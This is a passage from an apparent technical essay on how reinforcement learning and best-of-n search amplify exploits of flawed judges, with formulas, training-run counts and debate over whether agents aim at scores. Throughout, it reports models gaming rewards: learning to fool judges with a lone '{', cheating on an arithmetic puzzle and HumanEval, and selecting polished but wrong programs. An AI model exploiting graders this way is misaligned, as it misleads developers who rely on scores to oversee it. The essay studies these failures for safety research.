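This is about 1.9 at q = 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.7 at q = 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. The same exploit therefore changes the weights much more when the model rarely succeeds legitimately.

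Training can also move from a common exploit to a more reliable one that was too rare to take hold at first. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern had displaced the first by step 300, though its initial exposure had been as low as 0.89. Once most answers in a group use one exploit, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above the group's average.

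Exploits can also spread to tasks outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues report that models which learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle cheated on HumanEval too, a standard set of programming problems.

### Does training only reweight what the model could already do?

There is a substantial case that reinforcement learning changes models less than these examples suggest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models did better when k was large. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found. On this view, training makes models produce those solutions more often but adds no new ones.

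If the same is true of exploits, a model cannot learn one that its base model would never produce, which would protect against the strangest loopholes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work arguing that training on a model's own outputs cannot amplify an output with zero probability. But this is not enough to defend premise 4. Raising "Tuesday" from 0.16% to 47.7% was also reweighting, and reweighting on that scale makes np useless as a bound if p comes from the starting model.

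Other researchers dispute the claim itself. ProRL, a paper on prolonged training cited in the same study of new strategies, argues that training can make some problems solvable that the base model never solved even with extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves a model on simple sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then combine them into longer solutions that were absent before. This amounts to the three-step example with credit for each step, except that the credit can come from tasks other than the one that contains the exploit. If finding hidden files and editing configuration are useful on ordinary tasks, training on those tasks may make a model good at both, and an exploit that combines them then becomes much less rare.

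In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that whether training adds anything new depends on whether the starting model ever produces complete solutions within a feasible number of samples and whether it can carry out the individual steps. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. A modest amount of training on complete solutions was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

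The same reasoning applies to exploits. A run of 300 training steps with 256 answers each makes 76,800 draws. If only the complete three-step exploit earns a reward, the model has about a 7% chance of producing it even once. If the exploit's first step earns a reward by itself, two or three answers per batch are rewarded from the start. The contaminated examples in the arithmetic puzzle had the same role as Qu's training on complete solutions, because they gave the models a finished exploit to reinforce.

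In theory, however, partial credit is not always necessary. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that in some settings learning from final outcomes is no harder than learning from supervised intermediate steps, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the output. It also cites results that in many cases the base model must already have reasonable coverage of the desired outputs. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model can learn from any example that earns it a reward, so some exploits may appear and score well without becoming more common.

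*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Models trained this way also forget less than models fine-tuned on examples. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. These findings give some reason to expect that training on one task will leave unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged.

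It gives less reason to expect honest solutions. Suppose the original model produces an exploit with probability p and a genuine solution with probability s, and both earn full reward. Of all the models that always earn full reward, the one closest to the original keeps exploits and solutions in their original proportions, so exploits make up

p / (p + s)

of its answers. With p = 0.1% and s = 30%, that is about 0.3%, and staying close to the original protects very well. With the same p and an s of 0.001%, it is 99%. On a task that the model can seldom solve, the nearest way to a high reward is usually the exploit.

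Training can also do worse than this formula predicts. At the start of the runs with flawed judges, no single pattern made up much more than 4% of the model's answers, and the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of its answers to hard problems. If the original proportions had held, any one pattern would have made up at most about a fifth of the accepted answers. Instead, the winning pattern came to fill most of each group, probably because correct answers differ from problem to problem while "{" stays the same, so every reward for "{" makes it more probable on all the other problems.

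## A small effective number of candidates

For the three-step exploit, about 300 attempts with feedback were equivalent to roughly a million independent draws. Premise 6 of the objection is therefore about the effective number of candidates, which can be far larger or smaller than the number of outputs a system generates. A defender of the premise also has to say what this effective number is small compared with.

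### Selection measured in nats

One way to compare searches is by how far they move the output distribution. Suppose scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur. A random draw is equally likely to fall at any score quantile q, while the best-of-n winner falls there with density n · q^(n−1). The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log q, and log q averages −1/n for the winner. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the proposal distribution is therefore

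log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each further factor of ten adds about 2.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which researchers long treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. If a model gives just two answers, equally often, and one scores higher, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws. The formula is accurate when the system is unlikely to draw the same answer twice. That is usually true for long answers, but on prompts like "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues found a considerable gap between the formula and the actual divergence at only about 20 candidates.

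Solving the formula for n gives only a rough analogy between RLHF and a search over n candidates. If RLHF has moved a model 10 nats, the formula gives about 60,000 candidates, but that figure can be far too high or far too low.

In the earlier example, training raised an exploit from one output in a million to one in a hundred with a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats. Solving for n gives about 1.5 candidates, but best-of-n would need at least 10,000 to make the exploit that common. If training only changes a model's style, an average shift of 0.01 nats per token still adds up to a KL divergence of 40 nats over a 4,000-token answer. The formula converts this to about 6 × 10^17 candidates, though the model may be no closer to any exploit.

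The conversion from divergence to number of draws also depends on the kind of search. Beirami and colleagues analyse a system that keeps drawing until a score passes a threshold. If a draw passes with probability w, the system needs 1/w draws on average and its divergence is log(1/w). A divergence of 5.9 nats corresponds to an average of about 370 draws, compared with 1,000 for best-of-n.

Some training runs don't limit the total distance from the original model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, reports a KL penalty against a reference model that the developers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty slows drift between replacements but doesn't cap the total. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of zero for a trillion-parameter model.

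### Candidates that resemble one another

Suppose a system writes one draft and then makes n different revisions of it. The scores of the revisions will be correlated, because they all depend on the quality of the draft. If the scores are standard normal and every pair has correlation ρ, each can be written as

U_i = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · W_i,

where S is the part that all candidates share and the W_i are independent. Choosing among the candidates can't change S. The expected winning score is therefore √(1 − ρ) times that of n independent draws. Since the latter is about √(2 log n) for large n, the winning score is about

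√(1 − ρ) · √(2 log n) = √(2 log n^(1−ρ)).

To leading order, n correlated candidates are thus equivalent to n^(1−ρ) independent ones. This approximation is too low when n is of practical size, as the values for 1,000 candidates show.

| Correlation | n^(1−ρ) | Independent draws with the same expected winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 251 | about 320 |
| 0.5 | 32 | about 56 |
| 0.9 | 2 | about 4 |

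This discount applies when the candidates share something that chance could have made different, such as a draft. A defender of premise 6 can't apply it merely because a model's answers look alike, because separate answers from a model with frozen weights are still independent draws, and any similarity between them is already part of the proposal distribution.

The effective number of candidates in a search also depends on the exploit. Suppose a system writes 10 drafts and revises each 100 times. An exploit that depends on the plan of the draft, and occurs in one draft in 1,000, has 10 chances to appear, so the search finds it about 1% of the time. An exploit that depends on the last few lines, and occurs in one revision in 1,000, has 1,000 chances, so the search finds it 63% of the time. The correlation between scores doesn't distinguish these cases.

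### Counts from current practice

Selection can happen when a system answers a prompt, during training, across repeated attempts in deployment, and when developers choose which model to keep.

Published numbers of candidates are fairly small when a model is in use. Beirami and colleagues describe fewer than 1,000 candidates as the range of general interest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition with single answers and 86.7% with a vote among its answers; the developers' plot of the vote uses 16 answers per problem. Research on overoptimization uses more candidates, such as the pools of 12,600 answers per prompt in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). These counts also understate the strength of a search that chooses among blocks of text as the model writes,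 which according to Beirami and colleagues generally gives similar results with a tenth as many candidates.

Training involves far more answers. The total is the number of steps times the prompts per step times the answers per prompt, a formula that *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) uses to compare runs fairly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives similar details for a new training run of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) does so for Qwen3-4B. The largest total here comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose models were small enough to generate answers with very little compute.

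| Training run | Steps × prompts × answers | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 460 × 128 × 8 | 471,040 |
| OLMo 2 1B, each of two stages | 2,604 × 48 × 16 | 1,999,872 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 × 32 × 16 | 5,324,800 |
| Small research model | 20,000 × 32 × 128 | 81,920,000 |

Newer recipes use larger batches. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses 4,096 to 8,192 answers per step, so it would match DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total number of answers in 650 to 1,300 steps.

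Few public counts of repeated attempts exist for deployment, and one of the larger ones comes from an evaluation involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, whose isolation from one another failed in July 2026. The number of attempts can grow very large in ordinary use. A model that handles 10 million requests a day and produces an exploit once in a million requests will produce ten a day without any selection.

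Developers choose among far fewer candidates, but each one is a whole model. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) ran nine rounds of reinforcement learning on a robot planner and kept the version from round six, chosen on separate validation tasks. *Right Makes Might* (2026) reports the best of the versions saved every 20 steps for each training configuration. In *AgentJet* (2026), researchers asked an AI agent for the smallest batch size between 1 and 64 that still trained a model efficiently, and the agent compared seven sizes and recommended 16. Delegating this work to an agent makes it easier to try many more runs.

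Even nine candidates may be risky, because the exploit mass can be much higher for whole models than for single answers. In the arithmetic-puzzle experiments, two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without contaminated examples learned to cheat. Suppose one run in five produces a cheating model, and cheating models score highest on the developer's test. A developer who keeps the best of nine runs then selects a cheating model 87% of the time. A separate validation set helps only if the exploit doesn't work on it.

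### When counts add up

Candidate counts from separate searches add when all the draws come from the same proposal distribution, the same score is used to rank them, and only one is kept. If ten computers each draw 100 answers to a prompt and keep the best, and the system then keeps the best of those ten, the result is exactly best-of-1,000. This no longer holds if the final choice uses a different score.

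A training run doesn't meet these conditions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers were spread across many questions, and nobody kept only the highest-scoring one. The run covered its question set 1.6 times, so each question received about 26 answers on average. OLMo's two stages had fewer prompts. One had 29,689, with about 67 answers each, and the other had 7,499, with about 267 each. The number of answers per question is the relevant figure for an exploit that works on only one question, unless what the model learns on other questions makes the exploit more likely.

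For an exploit that works everywhere, such as the lone "{" that fooled some judges, every answer in the run is a chance to produce it. The expected number of times it appears is therefore the sum of its probability over all the answers. If that probability stayed at one in 10 million, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run would have had a 41% chance of producing the exploit at least once. But the probability changes once the exploit earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model generated 8,192 answers at a time, and the developers used each batch for 16 training steps. That makes 650 rounds of generation, and the proposal distribution could change from each round to the next.

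Late answers also differ from early ones because they reflect earlier selection. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trained a base model, Qwen3-1.7B, only on the 4,096 answers from the last step of a reinforcement learning run. The resulting model matched the final model of that run. On a set of mathematics problems, 2,048 of those answers were enough to do this, and training on just 16 left the model only 3.3 percentage points behind. Sixteen answers from the original model could hardly have done that. More answers also need not mean more selection. In the Qwen3-4B run, training accuracy levelled off after about 150 of the 460 steps, so about two-thirds of the answers came after most of the improvement.

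When one stage of selection follows another, their effects on an exploit's probability multiply. Suppose an exploit starts at one output in 100,000 and training makes it 300 times as common, the same increase it produced for the word "Tuesday" in the forest stories. The trained model then produces the exploit 0.3% of the time. If the system then picks the best of 16 answers, the factor-of-n bound allows a probability of up to 4.8%. Adding 16 to the number of training answers would greatly understate the effect of this last step.

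In deployment, answers to different users don't compete, so a larger user base doesn't make any single answer more likely to be an exploit. It does increase the expected number of exploits, which is the relevant measure for a disaster that only has to happen once. When a coding agent retries until its tests pass, however, each attempt is a candidate, and the agent is running the threshold search that Beirami and colleagues analyse.

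### The turnover budget as the yardstick

Whether 16 candidates, or 5 million, is a small number depends on the score. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates this. The developers trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards, such as checks against known answers and tests run on code. They avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. For the final model, R1, they did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, but they confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. If the batch size stayed at 512, those steps produced 204,800 answers, about 4% of R1-Zero's total. By the developers' account, even this smaller search was close to the most they could run on the preference-based rewards without risking reward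 hacking.

The natural yardstick is the turnover budget. Khalaf and colleagues call it the "hacking threshold" and give a way to compute it from Q(q), the average true value of candidates at score quantile q. For best-of-n, the threshold satisfies

∫₀¹ Q(q) · (1 + n · log q) · q^(n−1) dq = 0.

The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation using a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true values. The developer needs true values only once, for calibration, and could get them from a stronger but more expensive judge.

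Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, expected true value either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too general, because the earlier example in which one candidate in a hundred got 5 extra points by accident meets its conditions, yet the share of good winners rises, falls and rises again. By the weaker result in *Whether or Where?*, a developer who finds one peak can be sure it is the only one if Q(q) also has a single peak.

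The turnover budget is low when the score goes wrong among fairly ordinary candidates and high when it goes wrong only among rare ones. After a system has drawn n candidates, one more draw changes the expected result mainly through scores near quantile n/(n + 1). A score that stops being informative at the 75th percentile therefore has a budget of about 3, and one that stops being informative at the 99.9th has a budget of about 1,000.

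Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy deliberately made wrong at the top. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, ordinary best-of-n fell clearly behind a softened version, which picks at random but favours high scores, from about 50 candidates on. The softened version's expected true reward was about 10% higher. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger reward model. True reward rose and then fell for some proxies. Others conflicted with the larger model throughout, so it was best not to select at all. The experiment shows that turnover happens with learned scores, but it is a poor guide to where it happens in practice, because these proxies are tiny by current standards and the "true" reward was itself a reward model.

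### Measured budgets on real answers

*Whether or Where?* provides better measurements because it uses tasks whose answers a program can check for correctness. The 65 pairings of a task and a reward model mentioned earlier come from 13 reward models and five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge test, instruction following, and a set of short Python problems called MBPP+. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt.

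The six pairings whose top-scoring answers were worse than average all involved MBPP+, and their turnover budgets were tiny.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best number of candidates | Loss of correctness by 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 1 | 0.165 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 0.076 |
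| InternLM2 1.8B | 1 | 0.045 |

Only Eurus had a statistically clear rise and fall. It did best with 2 candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. InternLM2 7B, Starling and Nemotron were worse than a random choice from the start. The evidence for the smaller InternLM2 model and Skywork is weaker, because the benefit of stopping early was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

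The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of what it does. They were less likely to contain examples or checks of their own output. These are only correlations. The programs resemble the proposals Thomas and Kwa describe, which use sophisticated vocabulary to win over a judge, except that here the polish went with worse answers. These programs are not extreme, and a search of two candidates can find one.

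The turnover budget also depends on which model writes the answers. Eurus lost 17.8 points between its peak and 32 candidates when it chose among Claude 3 Haiku's programs, but only 1.1 points when it chose among Llama 3 8B's. The budget therefore applies only to a particular combination of task, reward model and proposal distribution, and a developer who changes any of them has to measure it again.

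Knowing the budget helps a lot in the few cases where it is low. The researchers used half of the data to set a limit on the number of candidates and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six bad pairings, but by less than one point across all 65 pairings.

These results moderately support the objection, since selection from 32 candidates was usually safe on average. But they don't show what happens with 1,000 candidates, let alone over a training run. The models are also old. The answers came from Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024, and the reward models are about as old. Newer reward models may have higher budgets, but they also have to judge answers from stronger models. The results for Eurus depended on which model wrote the answers, so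 the budgets may not carry over.

A further experiment in *Whether or Where?* used larger pools of candidates and some newer reward models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 school-level problems. Four reward models scored the answers in two formats, with and without the question. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, format and problem set, only one showed a statistically clear decline as the number of candidates grew. This was Tulu-3 8B scoring MATH-500 answers without the questions, where performance peaked at 4 candidates and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256. When Tulu-3 8B scored the same answers with the questions, performance peaked at 64 candidates, and the later decline of half a point could have been chance.

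A control experiment counts against the explanation that a reward model can't judge an answer without the question. When the researchers replaced each question with "[Question omitted]", Tulu's best number of candidates was 96, and there was again no clear decline. The answer-only format had also put the answer in the user's message instead of the assistant's. That change may have lowered the turnover budget to 4, even though the reward model and the answers were the same.

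## Which conditions are enough together

A measured turnover budget reflects all five conditions at once, so a developer can't use it to determine which of them a safe search needs. The conditions belong to two separate arguments. One is that more search is better when error is independent, so that argument doesn't rely on limiting search. The other is that a short search will usually miss exploits when they are rare, whatever the error's tail looks like.

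### The argument from independent error

If the draws are independent, and the error has a log-concave density and is independent of true value, the winner's expected true value never falls as the number of draws n grows. If we assume only that the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, instead of log-concavity, we can determine only what happens in the limit of large n.

*Whether or Where?* proves a stronger version for bounded true values that holds for every non-decreasing function of V, and so also covers disasters. One such function equals 1 when V is above some floor and 0 otherwise, so the probability that the winner's true value is below the floor never rises with n. For example, suppose one candidate in 100,000 has a true value of −5 and a standard normal error, like the other candidates' errors. Its score will be around −5, and it would need an error of about 8.5 to win a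 typical search of 100 ordinary candidates. A longer search makes it even less likely to win.

Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result under a different condition on the tail. Let β be the strength of the penalty, so that training maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model Q. The best possible policy gives each output x a probability proportional to

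Q(x) · e^(U(x)/β) = Q(x) · e^(V(x)/β) · e^(X(x)/β).

If the true value V and the error X are independent under the original model, the factor containing X does not affect the distribution of V. The policy is then as good as one trained on V with the same penalty, and weakening the penalty never lowers its expected true value. This requires the averages of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β) under the original model to be finite, which holds at every β only if both tails are lighter than any exponential. The error's density does not have to be log-concave.

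Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided V has no upper bound. They state this for light-tailed distributions in general, which is slightly too broad. If the error is exponential with mean 1, no policy maximizes the objective when β is 1 or less.

### The argument from rare exploits

This argument assumes that each draw is an exploit with probability at most p, whatever the earlier draws scored, that np is small, and that a chosen exploit is at most L worse than the candidate the search would otherwise have chosen. The search then chooses an exploit with probability at most np, by the factor-of-n bound, so the expected loss from exploits is at most npL. If p halves, the developer can draw twice as many candidates with the same guarantee.

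The bound implies only that exploits will seldom interfere. The search may still choose badly among the remaining candidates, so the bound doesn't show that selection improves anything. If a developer doesn't count the polished but wrong programs on MBPP+ as exploits, for example, p may be tiny while the search does worse than a random draw. If the developer does count them, p is too large for the argument to work.

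A small n also limits how high the winning score can go. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, where a θ below 1 allows heavy tails. Under a further assumption about how rewards relate to outputs, it gives a bound on the best-of-n reward that grows like (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only quadruples this bound. The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that heavy tails allow under a KL penalty. The result doesn't cover Student-t errors, whose tails fall more slowly. It also limits only the score, so an exploit with a modest score can still have a very low true value.

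### One population under both arguments

Suppose ordinary candidates have independent standard normal V and X, and one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit with a score of 10 and a true value of −5.

The calculation uses the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 2.51 for 100 draws and 4.38 for 100,000. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for it. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate it by the point below which a standard normal draw falls with probability 0.5264^(1/n), which is within 0.03 of both values. When all candidates are ordinary, the winner's expected true value is the expected maximum divided by √2, or 1.77 for 100 candidates and 3.10 for 100,000.

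At these sizes an exploit wins whenever the search draws one. With 100 candidates this happens 0.1% of the time, and the expected true value is

0.999 · 1.77 + 0.001 · (−5) ≈ 1.77.

With 100,000 candidates it happens 63.2% of the time, and the expected true value is

0.368 · 3.10 + 0.632 · (−5) ≈ −2.0.

| Candidates | Expected true value without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected true value with exploits |
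|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 63% | −2.0 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | almost 100% | −5.0 |
| 10^12 | 5.0 | 46% | 0.4 |

The turnover budget is about 2,500. Doubling the search from there adds 0.13 to the true value of an ordinary winner, but it also nearly doubles the chance of an exploit, which lowers the expected true value by about 0.18. Limited search protects here because np is small.

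The error in this population is technically light-tailed, because its tail beyond 15 is that of a normal distribution. Independence fails, but only because of one candidate in 100,000. The correlation between score and true value is 0.7065, compared with 0.7071 without the exploits, and an ordinary sample would not reveal the difference.

As the number of candidates increases, expected true value eventually grows without bound, as the theorem for light-tailed, independent error would predict, because some ordinary candidate eventually scores above 10. But an ordinary candidate does so only about once in 1.3 trillion draws. From a million candidates to ten billion, the winner is nearly always an exploit, and the search needs about 1.7 trillion candidates to do better than it did with 2,500. The largest training run in the earlier table produced 82 million answers, so a limit theorem can be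 true without describing the searches in dispute.

Now suppose that training raises the share of exploits to 1 in 100 and leaves the ordinary candidates unchanged. A search of 100 then picks an exploit 63.4% of the time, and its expected true value is

0.366 · 1.77 + 0.634 · (−5) ≈ −2.5.

The turnover budget falls from about 2,500 to 7. Training has multiplied p by 1,000, so np is 1 for 100 candidates, as it was for 100,000 candidates from the original model. A developer can count the factor of 1,000 in p or in the effective number of candidates, but not in both. The result is worse than −2.0 because the ordinary candidates selected in the remaining searches are the best of only 100.

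A KL penalty controls these exploits poorly. Under the formula for the best policy, expected true value peaks at about 0.7 when β is about 1.2, where exploits make up 2% of outputs. At β = 0.75, exploits make up 51% of outputs and expected true value is −1.9. Best-of-2,500 produces exploits about as often as the policy at β = 1.2, but its expected true value is 2.3.

### What each condition contributes

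| Condition | In the argument from independent error | In the argument from rare exploits | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed error | Needed in a stricter form | Not used | Average true value that never falls as the score rises |
| Error independent of true value | Needed | Not used | Average true value that never falls as the score rises |
| Independent draws | Needed for best-of-n | Needed only to keep p from rising | A limit on p that holds at every draw |
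| Rare exploits | Not used | Needed as part of np | Ordinary candidates that outscore the exploits |
| Small effective number of candidates | Not used | Needed as part of np | A smaller p |

None of the five conditions is sufficient alone. Independent error comes closest because it ensures that the best-of-n winner is on average no worse than a random draw, but with heavy tails a long search may do no better than that. Light tails did not prevent failure in the mixed population. A small n does not help if half of all draws are exploits, nor does a small p if n is large enough.

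None of these conditions is strictly necessary either. If the exploits in the example scored 3 instead of 10, a search of 100,000 candidates would find at least one 63% of the time but almost never choose it, because the best ordinary candidate would score about 6. A small np becomes necessary only when exploits outscore nearly everything else the search is likely to find. Developers should probably assume they do, since a loophole in a test often gets the maximum score.

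Independence is the hardest condition to judge, because dependence can help or hurt. In the jointly normal model of *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a negative covariance between goal and error helps. With a goal of variance 1 and an error of variance 0.5, true value makes up 67% of a very high score if the two are independent and 78% if their covariance is −0.3. Good candidates then tend to be underrated, so one that still scores highly must be very good. The covariance is also negative in the mixed population, but because of a few candidates with huge errors and terrible true values. A developer therefore can't tell from the sign of the covariance whether a search is safe.

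### Rare but very large losses

The bound npL depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. In the original mixed population, a search of 100 candidates picks an exploit once in a thousand times. If the exploit's true value is −5, the expected loss is less than 0.01. If it is about −1,770, the expected loss cancels the whole benefit of selection. If it is −1 million, the expected true value is about −1,000 for the search and −10 for a single random draw. Cutting the search from 100 candidates to one reduces the expected loss a hundredfold, but the system may still be unacceptable.

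Repeating short searches also raises the risk of choosing an exploit. A system that runs 1,000 separate searches of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of choosing at least one exploit, the same as in a single search of 100,000. If an exploit does only moderate damage, the short searches are much better than the single long one, because the other 999 or so still return good candidates. If one exploit does irreversible damage, those good results may not make up for it.

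Large losses also raise the amount of evidence a developer needs. Since m clean samples limit p only to about 3/m, the expected loss could still be as high as 3nL/m. With n = 100 and L = 1 million, keeping it below 0.1 takes 3 billion clean samples. The argument from independent error would avoid this problem, since under its assumptions more search never makes a disaster more likely, but exploits usually violate independence. A developer who can't collect billions of samples has to reduce L instead, for example by restricting what an output can do before someone has checked it.

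## What skeptics say about each condition

Critics of the argument from extreme solutions seldom discuss tails or exploit rates. Some say that real systems search too little to find extreme solutions. That is premise 6 of the objection, and it implies nothing about safety without other premises. Others say that learned systems do not choose among plans by score at all, which denies premise 1, that the system outputs the candidate with the highest proxy score. If they are right about a system, premises 2 to 6 do not matter for it.

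### Ten plans or a million

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the case for small search while discussing alignment researcher John Wentworth's proposal to find the general-purpose search process inside a trained model and point it at a goal the developers choose. Shah doubted that the models that matter would contain such a process. He argued that training strongly favors computational efficiency, and that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, which are learned shortcuts that suggest a good option directly. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might well compare 10 plans, or even a million, but then the outcome would depend mostly on how it came up with them.

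The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only an exhaustive search, which Yudkowsky agrees is impossible. A search of a million plans is still large, and it nearly always ended in an exploit in the population with one exploit per 100,000 candidates.

Shah's remark about where plans come from bears more directly on safety, because it makes the outcome depend on the exploit mass p. He argued that a new goal may not help much if the model keeps proposing the same plans, but he did not claim that p is small. He also meant his count to include guided methods such as A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial route to extend next. The candidates in such a search are not independent draws, so a million of them can amount to far more selection than a million independent draws would.

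Another participant agreed that the proposals contribute most to the result, but added that selection is easy and widely useful. Once a system's proposals are any good, generating a hundred times as many and keeping the best can improve the plan by a few standard deviations, provided the system can judge plans better than chance. Developers have since used this approach. In a later exchange, a reader called Shah's efficiency argument ironic in retrospect, because OpenAI's o-series reasoning models seemed to rely on the kind of inefficient search he had expected training to eliminate.

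Another forum commenter relied openly on the proposal distribution. The commenter described an agent that samples possible courses of events from a generator tuned on past ones that turned out well, evaluates some of them and picks a good one. The commenter argued that the agent's evaluations would not have to withstand inputs designed to fool them, because the generator would mostly produce possibilities like those that had worked before.

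This is the argument from rare exploits, with a reason to think p is small. The reason is good if "worked" means the result was good by the true standard. If "worked" means the result scored well, the tuning data will include past exploits, as it did in the arithmetic-puzzle experiments of Khalifa and colleagues.

### Agents that do not aim at the score

In a series of essays in 2022, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that an intelligent agent need not search for high scores. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a maximizer, which considers every plan and picks the one with the best grade, will find a plan that fools the grader, even if the goal is as simple as planting flowers or moving a strawberry. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that could withstand an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably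 smarter than the agent.

Turner's remedy is to change what the agent wants. He imagines a mother who can reform her lazy son in one of two ways. She can make him care about plans that she would rate as hard-working, or make him care about working hard. The results look the same at first, but the son who cares about ratings gradually learns how his mother rates things. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he spends time there. Much later, he discovers that she would give a rating of ten million to a meaningless scribble on a blackboard. The son who cares about working hard could discover this too, but he would have no reason to write the scribble.

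In the model, the two sons differ in their proposal distributions. The son who wants high ratings plans how to get them, so exploits become more common among his proposals as he learns more about his mother. Eventually even a short search will find one. If Turner is right, p depends heavily on what the agent is trying to do, and a developer can't estimate p from the number of possible plans.

Turner accepts that the hard-working son can make mistakes. Anyone who picks the best-looking of several options tends to pick an overrated one, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, and Turner knows of no way to avoid it in general. But he thinks its severity varies. If he is grumpy when he considers one of three research directions, he may choose badly, though he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. He believes that when he overrates a plan he would ordinarily consider, the error is fairly small.

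He also argues that this should remain true of smarter agents. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking uses its values to choose what to think about next. An agent that values diamonds, for example, can predict that simulating a superintelligence that tries to trick it will lead to fewer diamonds than improving its synthesis methods, so it works on synthesis. Its earlier thoughts influence later ones, so its candidates are not independent draws, but here that influence makes exploits rarer.

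This argument shows that feedback doesn't have to raise p, but it depends on the agent recognizing a dangerous line of thought before following it, and some errors don't look dangerous in advance. One reader imagined the hard-working son learning from popular neuroscience that an operation might cure his distractibility, asking a friend to perform it, and dying. Turner agreed this could happen and said he claims only that such agents don't seek out errors on purpose. But a search can favour errors without anyone seeking them, as best-of-n does even in the example with two normal variables.

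Turner's preliminary program for such an agent starts from an empty plan, draws five modifications from a model of the world, and adopts one if its predicted result is an improvement according to the agent's value for diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Turner warns that the program leaves a lot out, but as written it is a search that uses feedback and keeps its progress. Suppose each step of the earlier three-step exploit turns up in one modification in 100 and raises the rating. If the program keeps running and adopts each step when it appears, it completes the exploit after about 300 modifications, or 60 rounds of five. If it stops at the first round without an improvement, and no honest improvements are available, it completes the exploit about once in 8,500 runs. Knowing that the agent considers only five options per round therefore tells us little about its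 safety, which depends on when it stops and on whether its predictions would expose the exploit.

A reader objected more generally that Turner's account, by leaving out the programmer, hides a conflict without resolving it. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the agent comes to value diamonds as the agent understands them. If the two understandings differ, the agent may do something that it regards as a clever way to make diamonds and that the programmer regards as an exploit.

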